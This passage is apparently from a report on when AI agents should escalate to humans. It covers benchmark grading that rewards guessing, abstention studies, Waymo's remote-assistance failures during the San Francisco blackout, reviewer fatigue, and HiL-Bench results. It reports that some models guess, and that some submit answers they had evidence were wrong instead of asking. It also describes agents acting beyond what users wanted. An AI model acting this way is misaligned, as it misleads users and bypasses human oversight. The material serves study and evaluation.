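The third row matters most for anyone planning an upgrade. Reasoning alone made Qwen3.5-9B's predictions more accurate but also made it less likely to escalate, and it now acted alone too often. The two effects cancelled out, so its escalation decisions were no better than before. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this. GPT-5-mini did improve with reasoning alone, so the problem isn't universal. The reasoning runs also used only 50 cases per condition.

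Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, produced a far better score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in every test but one, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training. The one error was in a borderline case where both choices cost the same.

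When the researchers removed the accuracy signal, the score on the hotel and loan data fell to about 84%. The model did the same calculation with an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%, which tended to be too high. This rarely mattered at very high or very low cost ratios, where the right choice was the same for almost any accuracy. At a ratio of 4, where accuracy did matter, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The training had taught it to use a probability correctly but not to estimate one. A refund agent seldom receives a reliable figure for its own accuracy on a given case, so the 84% result is the better guide to what this training would do for the shop.

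### Graders that reward guessing

Most training discourages escalation. Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that abstaining never improves a model's expected score under this grading. A guess with even a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One leaves the remaining 30 blank, and the other guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. On average, the model that guesses scores 73 instead of 70, but it also makes 27 errors that the other avoids.

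Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model tries to repair a real program and tests check the repair. An agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted would fail the task, even if the question was sensible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure in training on human ratings, because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

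As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. For t = 75% the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). This is the cost rule again. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 4, so the cost ratio is 4 and the threshold is 75%. Under ordinary grading both lose 1 point, so the ratio is 1 and the threshold is zero. A developer who optimizes a model for a benchmark graded this way is in effect training it to treat a mistake as no worse than asking a question.

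### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models for this effect. Its 20 datasets include more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, along with questions that do. In one example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

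Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have. Abstention also declined in mathematics and science, the subjects in which such models improve most. Longer reasoning made one of these models more accurate, but its abstention stayed about the same on one dataset and got worse on another.

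The team also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Abstention generally improved while the model learned from example answers and human preferences. It fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Abstention on questions that lacked necessary details had already dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues think this is probably because the training examples contained few such questions.

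*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested that explanation more directly by controlling how many training examples called for stopping. The researchers trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. After ordinary training, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, responded to 8% of unanswerable word problems by stating that it could not solve them, down from 30% before. The researchers then replaced part of the training set with problems that another model had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the answer "I don't know" for those problems.

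When unanswerable problems made up 1% of the training data, the models barely improved at recognizing them. With 10%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognized 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and two of the other three models made similar gains. The smallest model needed 30%. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it dropped from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a competition set.

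The training seemed to carry over to factual questions, where the same model admitted ignorance 99% of the time, up from 9%. But all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable and all the answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had become reluctant to answer any factual question would have scored just as well.

The 1% result is discouraging for the refund shop. If triggers occur in 1 of every 1,000 requests, a realistic training mix would contain only a tenth of the share that was already too small in this experiment. Whoever trains the agent has to add many more triggers than real customers supply, and then check that the agent hasn't started to escalate ordinary refunds. Training on the score of HiL-Bench, a benchmark for asking people for help, is another attempt to reward the habit directly.

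In some of these failures, the agent seems to have noticed the problem and carried on anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable questions but still fail to abstain. This kind of failure is more hopeful because instructions can address it. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing when to abstain, the models abstained more often, with no significant rise in needless abstention.

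### Guessing rates in late 2026

The models in those experiments are now old, and later ones differ too much for a single trend to describe them. The best current comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. Its benchmark, which Declan Jackson and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), consists of difficult factual questions. Models lose points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. In the article launching the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, whereas a failed attempt can still be useful in work such as coding.

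The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. If every question a model can't answer counts as a trigger for escalation, this is close to a rate of missed escalations.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, both 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. It therefore guessed on somewhat more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

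A model that knows more can still guess more often when it doesn't know the answer. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but when it doesn't know, it gives a warning less than half the time. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, guesses far less often in such cases, 8% of the time. A user of Fable 5.2 would still see few wrong answers overall, because it knows so much.

A developer can apparently change the habit quickly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drop is good for anyone who wants a cautious model, but it also shows how much a shop's escalation rate could change when a supplier releases a new version.

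Graders have begun to change too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's main index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to not guessing. For a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses wrong on half the rest, one more guess raises the combined score only if it is at least 77% likely to be right. This threshold is close to the 75% that Kalai and colleagues use as an example, but it applies to only 15% of the index.

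These rates concern factual questions, and a model that declines to name an obscure court case will not necessarily escalate a parcel with the wrong weight. The shop can use the rates to choose which models to test, but it still has to run the tests.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

So far the agent has decided once, at the beginning or the end of a case. A long task gives it many chances to stop, and its evidence changes as it works. Shaikh treats this as a problem of optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics about when to stop collecting information and act. A small junior model works on a task and keeps updating the probability that it will succeed. At any step it can hand the task to a stronger senior model. If the junior model compares only handing over now with finishing alone, it should hand over when its probability of success is below:

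q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L

Here q is the senior model's probability of success, γ the penalty for handing off, L the loss from a wrong answer, κ the penalty for each further step, and T − t the number of steps left. The last term makes early handoffs more attractive, because many of the step penalties are still to come.

This formula leaves out a third option, working a little longer before deciding. In Shaikh's simulation, the junior model starts with a 60% chance of success and the formula's first threshold is 83%, so it hands off 62% of tasks after a single step. The optimal policy hands off early only when success looks very unlikely, because another step has little downside and brings new evidence. Its threshold stays below 10% until the last step, where it jumps to 75%. This policy reached 96.0% accuracy with handoffs on 40% of tasks, compared with 93.4% and 68% for the simple formula.

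Shaikh then added tasks on which the junior model was confidently wrong, meaning its signals looked like those of a success. When these made up 30% of the failures, accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handoff rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, although the junior model needed as much help as before.

Shaikh also ran a small test with real models, on 257 short programming tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of them alone, and one with 7 billion solved 80.9%. The smaller model's chance of success was estimated from how uncertain it was about each token (word fragment) it wrote. It handed a task to the larger model when this estimate fell below a fixed threshold of 50%. It handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7% overall. Handing over the same share at random would have given about 69%, so using the estimate added roughly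 5 or 6 percentage points.

The pair generated no more tokens in total than the smaller model did alone, because it abandoned hopeless attempts early. Counting tokens makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since each token from the larger model takes more computation. The test also covered only one pair of models and didn't try the optimal policy. But it does show why stopping early is difficult. At the start of an answer, the estimate separated future successes from failures no better than chance, and it did so best when the answer was complete.

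Shaikh's formula penalizes each extra step only for the computation it uses. But a refund agent can also take steps that nobody can undo, such as promising money before it notices the parcel's weight. Waiting for better evidence carries little risk while the agent is reading records, but much more once it starts to write to the customer or pay out money. A strict threshold therefore makes sense just before each step that the agent can't take back.

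## The people and queues that receive an escalation

When an agent stops before a step it can't undo, the outcome depends on someone who hasn't been following the case. That person needs enough context to decide, and the agent needs something harmless to do while it waits. Driverless taxis provide the fullest public record of how this works because they wait for help on public streets.

Waymo's self-driving cars can send questions to remote assistants. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants answer specific questions, and the car can reject their answers. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

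### What the receiver is told

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no crash. The car had detected the bus, stopped and sent its question to a person, so the only failure in the escalation was that person's answer.

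The NTSB has not yet established why the assistant wrongly answered "No." That answer sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have made it wait briefly. A second check before acting on "No" would have taken little time.

A refund ticket that reads "Approve 900 dollars?" can have the same weakness, because it encourages a quick yes. A better ticket would include the facts of the case, the agent's reason for doubt, and when it needs an answer.

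All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. The report cites the Austin bus as a reason to doubt this. All seven also refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, so outsiders can't work out the assistants' usual workload. The report also raises concerns about signal delay, which at Waymo is typically 150 milliseconds one way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. For a stationary car, that delay matters far less than the wait for a free assistant.

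### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its driverless taxis drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply.

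This mostly worked. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's post from three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But many requests for confirmation came at once and formed a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company wrote that it was adjusting them to its current scale.

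*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency filed it for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds the mayor's text messages.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
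| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:28 | City staff first call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue car |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
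| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Ten minutes after the call about Grant Avenue, the dispatcher was still on hold. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

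SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency warns that its staff were too busy to record everything and that it can't cleanly separate the cars' effects from those of the outage. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four.

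Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car can account for several of these stops, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops happened in ordinary traffic jams, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

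Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. The timeline mostly supports this. Requests surged almost an hour before the suspension, and most of the reports to the city came after the suspension, because cars already in the street still had to get out. A rule for suspending service therefore has to take effect well before the peak. It isn't obvious when Waymo should have suspended service, though, since the cars had coped with dark signals for most of the afternoon.

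SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text. The hotline failed in the same way six months later, under a heavier load.

### Why a shared cause swamps a well-staffed desk

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which escalates once every 100 hours, and a person needs six minutes to handle each case. The escalation desk then receives ten cases an hour, enough to keep one person fully busy. With three people on duty, each is idle two thirds of the time. If arrivals and handling times vary randomly as standard queueing formulas assume, about one case in eleven has to wait, and the average wait across all cases is 16 seconds.

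Then something makes all 1,000 agents escalate at once. That creates 100 person-hours of work, which takes three people 33 hours. If the agents resume work as their cases are settled and escalate at their usual rate, the queue takes about 40 hours to clear.

Growth makes this worse, but a manager who judges staffing by the usual wait would not see it. A bigger desk uses its people more efficiently because random peaks partly cancel out. For 10,000 agents, 14 people would be enough to keep the average wait at 16 seconds, whereas a tenfold increase in staff would have meant 30 people. But a shared cause now brings 1,000 person-hours of work, which 14 people need 71 hours to clear.

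During a surge, each escalation also delays everyone behind it in the queue. The cost rule for deciding when to ask charged 5 dollars for the refund worker's time, which is fair when nobody else is waiting. At the front of a queue of 1,000, one needless six-minute question delays 999 other agents by two minutes each, or 33 hours altogether. An agent with a fixed threshold ignores this delay and asks as often as it would if nobody else were waiting. Waymo's confirmation checks seem to have had this flaw, which mattered little for a small fleet on a normal day.

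Capacity may not have been the only problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He noticed that some of the stuck cars were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If an answer takes 30 seconds, which is a guess, 70 assistants could answer one question from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes, provided they ignored every other city. Longer delays would then suggest repeated questions, slow answers or a badly ordered queue.

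Sorting cases by urgency can help more than adding staff. If 30 of the 1,000 cases are urgent and the three people take them first, they finish those within an hour. In random order, the urgent cases would wait about 17 hours on average.

The harm also depends on what an agent does while it waits. A refund agent can tell the customer to expect an answer tomorrow, but a car stopped in an intersection blocks the road. Smith writes that if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, one in which a person must be ready to take over. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over when they can't reach an assistant in time, though this helps only if there is somewhere to pull over.

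### What changed afterwards

Waymo's most useful change was to handle requests with a shared cause as one case. It added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so they ask for help less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described a triage system and more training for hotline staff. It gave no figure for extra staff to handle surges, according to KQED.

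A regional message can replace a thousand questions with one decision, but a mistake in it reaches every car at once. It also works only for causes that somebody has foreseen. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see San Francisco's fireworks, Waymo cars again stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that the mayor asked California for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. In his letter, the mayor also mentioned reports that manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

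California had already tightened its rules. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. Companies must also report cars that get stuck and need a driver to move them, including whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, comes closest to a later official account of the blackout. It repeats the 1,593 stops and the 53-minute call, and attributes the stoppages to the failed signals without assessing Waymo's staffing. The 30-second rule limits the wait for an answer, but it doesn't limit how long the car may stay where it is after somebody answers.

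In November 2026, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before a storm and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Koopman had recommended something similar, but blackouts and earthquakes happen without a forecast. Smith told ABC7 that keeping the cars away from major events could help in the short term but isn't a permanent solution, because a hospital worker still has to get to the emergency room.

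### People who are rarely needed

A desk with enough people can still fail if they are out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft. An operator who once ran the plant by hand now monitors it and loses practice, then takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. Bainbridge added that even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The most successful automated systems need operators to step in least often, so they may require the largest investment in operator training.

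Driving researchers have measured how long people need to take over from an automated car. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally did worse. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A design based on the average time would therefore give slower drivers too little time. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were faster, which lends some support to staff drills. All these drivers were already in the seat with the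 road in front of them, whereas a refund manager may need extra time to find a password before handling an escalation.

People are also more likely to miss things that they seldom find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up in less time than they usually took to find one.

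Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed the explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people who press "no" hundreds of times often press it again by reflex, even when they have seen the target. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that the effect persisted in harder, more realistic searches. They concluded that people can still tell targets from other objects but become less willing to say "yes".

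Evidence from real work favours Wolfe's side. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%, a difference that reflex key presses can hardly explain.

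### Planted images as a remedy

Airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The software then shows the screener a message, either that the weapon they flagged was artificial or that they missed it. This gives screeners something to find and measures how often they find it.

A refund desk could do the same. Suppose ten of every 1,000 tickets are frauds. To raise the share that the staff see from 1% to 10%, the shop would have to add 100 planted frauds, which is 10% more work. If misses then fell from 30% to 16%, as in the 2005 experiment, the staff would catch between one and two more real frauds per 1,000 tickets. That is worthwhile if a fraud costs thousands of dollars, but probably not if it costs $50. The staff would also reject more honest claims, because they would be more willing to call any claim a fraud.

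Short bursts of practice may take less staff time. In the 2007 experiments, several attempts to make people less reluctant to report a target failed, but brief retraining with many targets and full feedback worked. People then kept a better standard during long periods with few targets and no feedback. For the shop, this could mean twenty minutes of prepared cases at the start of a shift. The experiments didn't test whether the benefit would last in an office, where people review tickets instead of pictures.

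### Loss of skill

Planted cases can restore attention, but they may not restore a skill that has faded. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

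A drop of six percentage points is large for experienced doctors in so short a time, and the explanation is in dispute. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The total number of examinations at the centres, with and without the software, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors may have found less because they were busier. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The result is a reason to test receivers without their AI tools from time to time, but it doesn't show how fast a refund worker's judgement would decline.

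### Approval fatigue

The opposite problem arises when an agent asks constantly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission requests, and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% doesn't prove inattention by itself, because a careful user of a good agent would also approve almost everything. To tell the two apart, testers would have to include requests that should be refused.

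A manager who sees one ticket a month and a developer who sees 200 prompts a day need different help. More cases would give the manager practice but make the developer even less attentive. Both can still suffer from the effect that Wolfe and colleagues measured, which depends on how rarely the right answer is "stop". Removing needless requests raises the share that should be stopped without planting test cases, but it also gives the receiver less practice.

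Anthropic's solution, the classifier that is now the default on several plans, works in two steps. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, a fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and a slower second check reduced this to 0.4%. However, the second check also raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share missed after both checks could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier is a large improvement for a user who approves everything unread, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

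After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. A request that follows three refusals is much more likely to deserve attention than an ordinary prompt. If there is no user to ask, the system ends the session. That is a reasonable default for a coding agent, because a stopped program usually doesn't obstruct anyone.

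## Tests that plant a reason to escalate

Instead of waiting for a real trigger, testers can plant one by setting up a situation in which the right response is to escalate, such as a refund request with a necessary fact removed. They have to make sure that it would really be wrong for the agent to continue without escalating. They also have to interpret the scores carefully, because triggers are far more common in these tests than in real use.

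### Turning an ordinary case into a trigger

It is easiest to start with a case the agent already handles well. For example, a customer returns a $150 lens, and the shop refunds the price minus a deduction that the warehouse sets after inspecting it. The tester can remove a needed fact by deleting the deduction from the record. To make the request ambiguous, the tester can put two lenses on the order and have the customer ask for a refund on "the lens". To create a contradiction, the tester can add one inspection note that describes a cracked lens and another that describes an unopened box.

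Two checks then show whether the trigger works. First, the agent should almost never reach the right result when it has nobody to ask. If it often does, it can guess or find the answer and has no need to stop. Second, the agent should almost always succeed when it is given the missing fact at the start. If it doesn't, the case is hard for some other reason. The two-lens request fails the first check because a guess is right half the time. The tester could fix this by putting forty lenses on the order, or by grading whether the agent asked before it paid instead of whether it paid the right amount.

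### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 300 tasks. The team works at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data to train them. Half the tasks involve changing real programs, and half involve writing SQL database queries. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, where their instructions were complete. Trained annotators then added three to five "blockers" to each task, 1,131 in all.

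Missing information accounts for 42% of the blockers. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a quick one is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that lists schools in the south. Each task had to be one that the reference models passed at most 5% of the time without help, and that at least one model passed close to 90% of the time with all the answers supplied.

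Each blocker also had to meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, prevent a correct solution, and have a single definite answer. The agent must not be able to find that answer in the files or guess it, so annotators rejected common defaults such as three retries. Resolving one blocker must not reveal another. The blocker must also arise from the existing task, because no reasonable engineer would think to ask about a requirement unrelated to it.

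Agents discover most blockers only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the SQL questions but couldn't look at the databases, it asked about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most blockers. Similarly, the refund agent learns about a false parcel weight only when it opens the warehouse record.

In this benchmark, another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the person. It compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". When checked against human labels, it recognized 91% of valid questions, so an agent that asked one valid question per blocker and never rephrased would get every answer in only about 70% of tasks. The simulated person also replies at once and never gives a wrong answer. HiL-Bench therefore tests whether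 an agent notices a gap, decides to ask and words the question well, but it barely tests the queue or the receiver.

### Ask-F1 and the first results

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two rates. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asked a valid question about. Precision is the share of its questions that targeted a blocker. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

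Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would give 44%, which is far too high for an agent that asked 46 useless questions.

The benchmark also reports pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three runs.

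| Model | Pass@3, all facts given | Pass@3, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
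| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Pass rates fell partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent that finds each of four blockers 61% of the time finds all four in about 14% of runs. Its chance of finding all four in at least one of three independent runs is about 36%, close to what Opus 4.6 scored on SQL. A refund case with a single trigger would be much easier to pass. Recall is a better measure of how often these models noticed a blocker and asked about it, and it was also low.

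Programming was harder than SQL for every model. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in programming tasks with the usual choice because they know so many common engineering habits, whereas an undefined business term is easier to recognize as a gap.

The models also failed in different ways. OpenAI's models mostly didn't notice that anything was missing. For example, when asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the gap but carried on. In 8 of the 20 SQL failures that an AI judge attributed to a wrong goal or invented facts, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, although it could have asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on SQL, 6.6 per task, but only about a third of them addressed a blocker. A team that knew only the pass rates couldn't tell whether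 its agent needed to get better at noticing missing information, deciding when to ask, or asking the right questions.

### Training on planted triggers

The same team trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. In reinforcement learning, the model received 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it received up to 1 more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. The researchers trained it on 120 tasks from one domain and kept 30 for testing.

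Precision, recall and pass@3 all improved on the test tasks. A model trained only on SQL also got better at asking in programming tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone.

The transfer makes tricks specific to SQL an unlikely explanation. But every task in both domains had at least three blockers, so the model could have learned that something is always missing. The reward would encourage this. In a task with four blockers, a question that hits a new one earns a total of 0.55 points, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%. The rise in precision suggests that the model did more than ask at every opportunity. Still, a refund agent trained this way might question customers whose requests are clear, and only tests on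 tasks with nothing missing would reveal this.

### The software around the model

The first study used SWE-agent, a research harness. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses. With standard settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 3%. The same models had passed 29% and 27% in SWE-agent, though perhaps on a different selection of tasks. Some of the commercial harnesses strongly discourage or block questions once the agent has finished planning.

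Better instructions helped both products, but each responded most to a different change. Codex rose to 53% when the instructions said it must ask or it would fail, and its questions went up from 0.5 to 4.7 per run. The same wording brought Claude Code only to 12%. Claude Code responded more to the removal of a clause that had let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer, and its best result was 15%. A shop should therefore test its agent in the harness it will use. It should also be wary of copying the Codex instruction, "You will fail this task if you do not ask", because nearly every refund can be handled without asking, unlike the tasks in HiL-Bench.

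### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do far better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Opus 4.6 scores 38% in this ranking but 24% in the paper, so the setup has probably changed. Even within the ranking, though, Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6. Two thirds of the tasks are public, which may have helped developers train for them.

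AI systems are still worse at asking for help than at solving tasks. Claude Opus 5 scores 57% on HiL-Bench, but Scale Labs lists it at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of programming tasks. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different tasks and harnesses.

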